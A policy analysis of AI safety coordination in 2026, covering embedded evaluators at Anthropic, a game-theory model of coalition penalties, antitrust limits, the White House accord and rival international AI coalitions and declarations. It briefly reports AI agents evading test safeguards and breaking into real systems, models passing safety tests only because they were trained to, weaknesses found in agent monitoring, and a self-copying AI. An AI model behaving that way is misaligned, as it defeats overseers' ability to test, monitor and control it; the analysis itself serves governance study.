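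1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and called on governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

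Amodei does not insist on this order. He divides the third step into four levels of difficulty, which Huamani and Chan (2026) describe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps under a global standards body. The third would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and Amodei compares this limit to Cold War limits on missiles that left each side with a deterrent. The hardest would substantially limit the overall pace of AI development, or even pause it.

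The plan resembles the strategy of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in which the most eager members start and the others join later. However, Anthropic's first step did not reward companies that copied it or penalize those that didn't. Its rivals would follow only if they found the example persuasive or expected governments to make it compulsory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would follow.

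### Evaluators inside the company

A company that wants to prove it is holding back can let an outside evaluator read its files and publish a conclusion. If it opened the files to competitors instead, they could use them to catch up. Amodei compares outside evaluation to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside the bank's own staff.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. It gave the six evaluators equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can publish their conclusions without the company's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can remove confidential information from what they publish.

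METR's first two reports under this arrangement came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It described the redacted evidence in general terms where it could.

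The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with a veto might well have blocked that finding, so the publication right seems useful. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would still have to trust METR on much of the reasoning.

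Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told Huamani and Chan that outside audits would remain voluntary and "company-controlled" until the companies settled their commitments and made them public. METR's unwelcome finding partly counters this claim, but the redactions and the voluntary access support it.

A further difficulty is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Yet Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic itself thinks money from a common pool or from governments would be better, as Stanciuc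 notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). METR has received access to AI models and computing credits from several of the companies it assesses.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make safety claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because it was trained to pass such tests. An accountant can check a balance sheet against accepted rules, but METR has to develop many of its rules as it goes. Continuing access could help it develop them, since evaluators could watch a model during training and question the people who built it.

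### When joining pays

How good the evaluators are also affects whether other companies join. Suppose a coalition of AI developers can penalise members that break its rules. Membership is worth $10 million to a company for each percentage point of the world's frontier AI capacity that the coalition covers, because customers and governments trust a larger coalition more. Following the rules costs $300 million. A member that secretly breaks them saves that money and gains another $200 million from its head start, but spends $100 million hiding the breach. Before any penalty, cheating therefore pays $400 million more than following the rules.

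Evaluators catch half of the cheats, but they also wrongly penalise one honest member in ten. If the penalty is *F* million dollars, following the rules pays better than cheating when

(0.5 − 0.1)*F* > 400, or *F* > 1,000.

If the coalition covers *c* per cent of frontier capacity and outsiders get nothing, an honest company gains by joining when

10*c* − 300 − 0.1*F* > 0.

At 60 per cent coverage, *F* must be below 3,000. A penalty between $1 billion and $3 billion therefore deters cheating without driving honest companies away. The table shows what happens when the conditions change.

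| Share of frontier capacity covered | Cheats caught | Honest members wrongly penalised | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10% | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 60% | 20% | 10% | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 60% | 50% | 5% | $0.9 billion | $6.0 billion |

If evaluators catch only one cheat in five, no penalty works, because one large enough to stop cheating would also frighten off honest companies, which might be penalised by mistake. If evaluators catch half of the cheats, a penalty can work only once the coalition passes its tipping point of 40 per cent of frontier capacity. A larger penalty discourages cheating but frightens off more honest companies, while more accurate evaluators help with both problems.

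Assuming that outsiders get nothing overstates the coalition's appeal. A developer that stays out can win customers from members that have slowed down, and more of them as the coalition grows. If this gain is worth $4 million for each percentage point of the industry the coalition covers, the tipping point rises from 40 to 67 per cent. At $6 million, the coalition could not attract an honest company even if it covered the whole industry.

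These amounts are invented, and real companies could not estimate them with much confidence. But the calculation shows a weakness in the arrangements of 2026. Even if evaluators caught every cheat and never made a mistake, cheating would still be profitable unless it brought a loss of more than $400 million. A company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine. It may lose employees, customers or government contracts, which could be a serious loss for a company that depends on a reputation for safety, but a developer without such a reputation has less to lose.

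### Antitrust law and who writes the rules

Amodei's first step raises few legal problems, because a company can invite evaluators without consulting its competitors. The second is harder because American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products more slowly could be one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

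Companies can often legally agree on technical standards if the process is open and is not used to exclude competitors. They could probably share a method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. A joint decision to delay the next generation of models by three months would be much riskier. Amodei therefore wants the government to permit some forms of coordination.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would then write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable because leading companies could choose standards that only they can afford to meet. Governments could reduce this risk by limiting a waiver to named safety measures, publishing any agreement made under it, and giving smaller and foreign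 developers a say, though the rules would then take longer to write.

The media scholar Dave Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. An equal slowdown would help the leader keep its position, and Amodei writes that developers could do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Anthropic's interest in the proposal does not make it wrong, and a company far behind could have proposed it with just as much self-interest. But that interest is a good reason to let someone other than the leader decide how long the slowdown lasts.

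David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says the companies are already free to slow down, and he is partly right. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, and Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. But a company that is free to slow down on its own still has a reason to wait for its rivals.

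### The White House accord

The US government preferred to obtain promises from the companies rather than grant a waiver. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of Musk's SpaceX) signed a four-point accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as continued self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

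The companies accepted the accord's first deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each of the six companies must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The deadlines remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

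By early December, Anthropic had carried out more of Amodei's plan than OpenAI had, though neither had got far beyond the first step.

| Part of the plan | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | METR team at work since October; agreements with Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio | Promised; two outside specialists tested its monitoring of AI agents for three weeks |
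| Slower training | Reported for some reinforcement learning | Reported for some reinforcement learning |
| Common standards | Signed the accord; internal standards due in January | Signed the accord; internal standards due in January |
| Shared limit on the pace of progress | None | None |

The two specialists at OpenAI came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR says they found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring. The test was useful, but it covered one system for three weeks, which is much less than continuing access to the company.

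### Amodei's proposals for a law

In November, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a more general power to pace development. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

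A law could impose a real penalty for cheating and cover developers that never volunteered, which the companies cannot do by themselves. If it required each company to delay, competitors would not need to agree on a delay among themselves, which would remove much of the antitrust problem. Gomez's objection would be weaker because elected legislators would make the final decision, although foreign developers would still have no vote. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. That danger is greatest if Congress copies the leading companies' existing practices into law, because those companies already follow them and smaller ones might not.

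### If China does not follow

Even a strict American law would not bind Chinese developers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" at present because it would need so much coordination between companies and governments. If American companies slowed down alone, they might lose their lead without making the world much safer.

Amodei responds that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress gives up little strategic advantage, and that export controls on chips can help preserve the lead. How long developers can wait depends on the size of that lead. Scher and colleagues estimated it at six months, which would shrink by a third to a half during a wait of 60 to 90 days if all other progress also stopped, though Amodei does not propose that. One such wait seems manageable, but waiting before every new generation could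 use up the lead within two or three rounds unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

Chinese companies may have their own reasons for caution, since an AI system that escapes control would endanger them too. Three of them signed the Seoul commitments. But American companies could not safely rely on that caution without a way to check it, and METR has no team inside a Chinese developer comparable to the one at Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could warn one country about an accident in the other, but it would not show whether either had slowed down.

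## States divide into rival AI coalitions, 2026

By the end of 2026, the United States and China each led an AI coalition that did not include the other. The American group, Pax Silica, coordinates supplies of chips and minerals, while China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) promises poorer countries better access to AI. Smaller powers issued two statements on the safety of frontier models: a call led by Finland and Norway in September and the Paris Call in November. Neither the coalitions nor the statements limit what a developer may train or release.

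| Group | Who is in | What binds them | Can others join? | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia; then Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India | A political declaration | Yes, by signing the declaration | A place in joint supply projects |
| WAICO, July 2026 | 29 states | Membership of an organisation designed without safety rules | Yes, any sovereign state under the proposed design | Help with access to AI |
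| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission | Nothing | Yes | Nothing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and ten companies | Voluntary promises | Yes | Nothing |

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched the Pax Silica coalition in Washington on 12 December 2025. Its members promised to cooperate on everything that goes into AI, from minerals and electricity to chip factories and data centres. China, which the declaration does not name, refines most of the world's rare earths and had restricted exports of them earlier that year, so its customers wanted other suppliers.

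The Netherlands attended the launch without signing, although its company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026 and India in February, each at its own ceremony. The United States was adding members one at a time, as Prussia had in the 1830s. The Gulf states brought cheap energy and money to invest, and India brought engineers and a very large market.

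Members of Pax Silica don't promise to test models or slow down AI development. The group could still matter to a safety agreement, because Trager et al. and Scher et al. both propose withholding chips from countries that stay out. But its members would first have to agree on safety rules, and the US government has preferred voluntary promises even at home.

The US government can withhold models as well as chips. In June 2026 it restricted foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the EU responded by calling for cooperation, according to MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*. Any government that relies on American models now has a reason to want guaranteed access or a supplier of its own.

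### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China could still sign the same text if it required very little of them. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, they and more than eighty other governments endorsed a voluntary declaration on AI. China was also preparing its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 states signed up in July 2026.

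Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, examined the plan a month before the signing. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They compared WAICO with fourteen other AI institutions and agreements, scoring how strongly each one's founding text emphasised certain principles, with 0 for no emphasis, 0.5 for some and 1 for a lot. They then calculated each one's orientation:

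orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The scale runs from −2 to +3. A charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership also earned one point each. The table shows seven of the fifteen.

| Institution or agreement | Who may join | Orientation | Formal machinery, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any sovereign state | +2.0 | 1 |
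| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Any state | 0 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | A small group | −1.0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share its values | −1.0 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that share its values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

WAICO had a name, a host city and a purpose, but nobody had settled who would pay for it or how it would make decisions. Guey and colleagues expected it to work mainly as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries could agree on a position to take to the United Nations. They also saw it as an example of what political scientists call competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution instead of trying to change existing ones.

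### Shared values or an open door

Guey and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing members. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich countries founded in 2020, admits states that share its commitment to democracy and human rights. These states already agree on a lot, so they can write rules more easily, but there are fewer of them. Under WAICO's plan, any sovereign state can join. This can attract many more governments, including undemocratic ones, but they may agree on very little.

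The study's scores partly support this trade-off. The four bodies that select members by shared values average 3.5 out of 5 for formal machinery, while the four open to every state average 2. But the Bletchley and Seoul summits and a statement by the BRICS countries also involved limited groups and average only 1.7, so excluding states doesn't by itself create an institution. Formal machinery is also a poor measure of strictness, since the Global Partnership scores 4 but cannot order its members to do anything.

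The researchers scored public documents using their own judgement and have not yet tested whether other people would give the same scores. They also took WAICO's orientation from a founding statement, while some of the other texts had undergone years of legal negotiation. Governments tend to promise openness at the start, when it requires nothing of them.

A test of values can also stop a coalition from widening. China could let inspectors into a data centre without changing its system of government, but it could not join a coalition that required its members to be democracies. A coalition could instead admit states based on their conduct. Trager and colleagues would certify any country that supervised its AI developers properly, and the Montreal Protocol let a non-party keep trading if it proved that it followed the rules. This approach can keep the rules firm while allowing a rival to join,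 but it requires good verification.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a statement on frontier AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They left the statement open for other leaders to endorse.

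At publication, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The next day, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister had both signed.

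In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain scientific expertise. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds.

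The signatories included countries with different political systems, such as Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But their statement was about safety, which in the WAICO study is mostly the concern of groups with restricted membership. A wide group can therefore agree to put safety first, at least in a non-binding statement.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories, as Stanciuc noted, so the main request was addressed to companies whose governments had mostly not signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline.

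### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, France produced its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. Both governments and companies signed the declaration.

Published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four research and civil society groups, and notes that the declaration remains open and the list is changing. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch list of states is later and longer, so it is probably more complete.

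The other nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google and Meta had joined the White House accord in September, so they were willing to make voluntary promises to their own government. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call.

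Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The Canadian version may be an earlier draft, but the omission could matter because verification is the hardest of these for governments and companies to accept.

### Did the September group grow?

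The two lists share five countries.

| Signed both | Signed only the September call | Signed only the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

The number of states fell from twenty in September to nine in Paris, and only a quarter of the September states signed again. The European Commission is also missing from the Paris lists. But France, Britain and Japan, three of the six large powers absent in September, did join in Paris, along with companies that build frontier models.

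A coalition that widens normally adds members to one set of rules, but at Macron's meeting, as at the earlier AI summits, a new host wrote a new text and collected signatures from scratch. The fifteen states that signed only in September have not withdrawn from anything. Some may not have been at the meeting or may have needed more time to approve the text, and the Paris signatories cite the September call as groundwork.

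The contents changed as well.

| Subject | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by outsiders | Mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluation | Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate and proportionate to the risk |
| Evaluators' access | Enough to assess the risks | Consistent with existing practices |
| Shutting models down | Not covered | Developers will have a way to stop models they control, including during training and internal use |
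| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Governments and companies share information and consider a joint mechanism |
| International institution | UN members should explore one | Existing networks should make results more comparable |
| Whistleblowers | Not covered | Governments will provide secure and confidential channels |

The Paris text is weaker on testing because evaluation only has to be consistent with existing practices, so a developer can keep its promise by continuing what it already does. But three of the largest American AI companies made promises in Paris about their own models, whereas the governments in September were asking others to act. The shutdown promise also covers training and internal use, much of which falls outside the Council of Europe's convention. Whether the Paris text counts as a dilution depends on whether those companies would have signed anything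 stronger.

The Paris signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. That could make it cheaper for a small country to judge a model, which is the kind of benefit Hale's theory of catalytic cooperation relies on. Several signatories publish their models' weights. Developers acknowledged the danger of someone removing the safeguards from such models, but did not say what they would do about it.

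Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as lacking teeth, and points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, an evaluation cannot settle whether a developer should release its model. Two companies could publish the same test result, and one could treat it as a reason to stop while the other went ahead.

The companies promised to comply strictly with safety standards that the responsible national authorities set or recognise. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, that mainly means the US government, which did not sign and had set few binding standards. The promise means more in the EU, where the AI Act already imposes duties on developers and provides for fines.

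Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to explore cooperation on AI, including computing, military AI and sharing knowledge about testing advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. The two governments already trust each other and could have made at least the exchange of safety information binding, but they chose not to. The need to satisfy reluctant members therefore does not fully explain why the larger groups have no obligations.

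### Belonging to more than one group

The groups overlap despite their leaders' rivalry. Of the ten Pax Silica members in the first table, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call, and Britain and Japan signed the Paris Call. Neither text requires signatories to stay out of other groups. Members of the rival German customs union of 1828, by contrast, promised not to join any other.

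Suppose a club with strict safety rules offers a country benefits worth 5, but following the rules offsets 3 of that. An open organisation offers benefits worth 3, and membership offsets 0.5. The country then gains more from the open organisation (2.5) than from the club (2).

| Choice | Benefits | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict club only | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Open organisation only | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
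| Both | 8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

If the country can join both, the open organisation doesn't harm the strict club. If it has to choose, it prefers the open organisation, even though it would have joined the strict club if that were the only option. To attract the country, the club would then have to add benefits worth more than 0.5 or weaken its rules.

Export controls could force governments to choose between rival coalitions. If the United States sold advanced chips only to countries that kept Chinese systems out of their data centres, a government could not have both in its data centres. Conflicting technical rules would have a similar effect. A developer that has to pass one test for Shanghai and another for Brussels pays for both, and a small country may accept whichever test the companies it depends on have already passed.

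### A coalition of democracies first

Amodei argued for starting with democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), two years before he proposed a slowdown. In his proposal, a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, deny chips to its adversaries, develop AI faster than they could and use it to gain a military advantage. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. More countries would join over time, until even the coalition's strongest opponents preferred a deal to continued competition. His plan of September 2026 begins with evaluators inside companies and adds safety standards, but it still puts agreement among democracies before agreement with authoritarian governments.

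This strategy uses the rewards and penalties of a climate club and relies on the effect that Ploeckl found in the Zollverein, where each new member made it more costly for the others to stay out. But Saxony, surrounded by a single customs border, could not have replaced the markets it would have lost by staying out. China has a huge market, its own AI developers and a growing chip industry, so in this respect it is closer to Hamburg, which had its own port and stayed out for decades.

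The physicist Max Tegmark opposed the plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), arguing that a coalition that won the race would still lose control of its AI, because nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people. Amodei took part of this objection seriously when he later called for a slowdown. But slowing down makes the plan harder to carry out, because the coalition needs its lead both to bargain with China and to have time for safety work. Every month it uses for safety work reduces its bargaining power, unless export controls slow China by as much.

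A further difficulty is that no such coalition existed in 2026. Pax Silica includes two monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and has no safety rules. Bahrain, another monarchy, signed both statements on safety, while the United States signed neither. Supporters could argue that a working coalition matters more than a strict test of democracy, but members would then struggle to justify excluding China as undemocratic while admitting a Gulf monarchy. A test based on conduct would be easier to defend and would give China a way to qualify.

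### Middle powers first

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should build different coalitions for different problems, because any one of them would be weak negotiating alone with a great power. He said Canada was working with similar democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest technology companies. Canada later signed both the September call and the Paris Call.

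In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues propose a much more forceful role for middle powers, as a coalition that would put pressure even on the superpowers, starting with trade restrictions. The pressure would increase as more countries joined, which is how a climate club is supposed to reach its tipping point.

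Middle powers control some things that frontier developers need. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines, Japanese materials, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. The Netherlands signed both texts and Japan signed in Paris, but South Korea signed neither, and Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard to include. These suppliers also earn a great deal from American customers and rely on American technology, including parts for the Dutch machines. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence as well. The US government therefore knows that the suppliers would badly hurt themselves if they carried out a threat to withhold supplies from American developers.

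Access to markets is a more realistic source of influence. The EU's AI Act already applies to American companies that offer models in Europe, and its fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Other middle powers could recognise the same tests, so that a company that failed them would lose several markets at once. This would affect models on sale more than those developers use only internally. If American developers or their government withheld the best models in response, consumers and businesses in the middle powers would suffer much of the harm.

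Even without much leverage, a small group can prepare methods that larger powers might adopt later. It could agree on what counts as a serious incident, train inspectors and try out equipment for checking how a data centre uses its chips. The Paris signatories have promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models. If the resulting tests are reliable, the United States and China could use them without accepting anyone else's political leadership.

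### Washington and Beijing first

Since most leading developers are American or Chinese, an agreement between those two governments would immediately cover most frontier AI development. Tegmark proposed that each government set binding safety standards for its own companies, because neither would benefit from an AI system that escaped control. They could then align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. Neither government would need to trust the other at first, since each would be acting to protect itself.

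The two governments have taken a few small steps. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. By November 2026 the White House had moved towards the hotline for AI incidents, an early measure that would come well before inspections or limits.

During the Cold War, rivals moved quickly from a hotline to limits on nuclear testing. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. That August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They opened the treaty to all states, and more than a hundred others joined.

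Most of those states gave up little by joining because they had no nuclear weapons to test. France, which already had them, and China, which soon would, both refused to join and later tested weapons in the atmosphere. An agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI could widen in the same uneven way. Most countries would give up little by joining, but the few that were close to building frontier models would have the strongest reason to stay out.

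The 1963 test ban treaty also left out underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. They could detect most other tests from abroad, as scientists later detected illegal CFC-11 emissions. A foreign government may be able to find a large data centre, but it cannot tell from a distance whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model, so an AI treaty that covered only what outsiders can observe would leave out most of what it was meant to control.

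Other countries may also dislike rules that two powers wrote for them. WAICO's emphasis on sovereignty and the September signatories' concern about unequal access both reflect this worry. Offering outsiders safe models and a share of the benefits would help, though the two founders would have to agree on what to offer. Neither founder seemed ready for much more than the first steps. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues identified two obstacles, American reluctance to accept limits by treaty and Chinese reluctance to let outsiders examine confidential models. Both would also apply to inspections between the two countries.

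### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House expect little binding agreement before a crisis or a change in political incentives, as does the policy writer Anton Leicht. Leaders in Washington and Beijing currently see more to gain from being ahead than from being careful. If that is the main obstacle, changing who starts the coalition or how it admits members will make little difference until those leaders change their view.

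Governments can act quickly after a disaster, as they did after Chernobyl. The nuclear reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours for two days. That September, governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. It needed only three states to enter into force, which it did in October, six months after the explosion.

They could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. States had been unwilling to make the guidelines binding until Chernobyl, but much of the text was ready. Governments didn't adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. It relies on national reports and review by other members, and has no penalties.

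The AI incidents of July 2026 were a smaller test of whether a crisis leads to a treaty. Within four months, governments had issued two statements that mentioned such dangers, but neither created an obligation. Either the incidents were too small or governments need more than a frightening event to act. People who expect a crisis to produce a treaty can always say that the last one was not serious enough, so their prediction is hard to disprove.

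A larger incident might also push governments apart. If an AI system damaged a power grid, the country affected might suspect a deliberate attack. It could respond by building stronger AI systems and cutting off foreign access instead of accepting inspections. Unlike a reactor accident, an incident involving an AI system that had copied itself widely might keep doing harm while diplomats negotiated.

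Political incentives can change without a disaster. Voters may blame leaders for AI-related job losses or fraud, insurers may refuse to cover developers that skip tests, or a government may discover that it cannot control its own systems. The coalitions' earlier work would still be useful then. The Paris signatories have committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, and they see value in classifying incidents the same way. If they work out the details, governments will have a text they can quickly make binding, as they did with the nuclear agency's guidelines in 1986.
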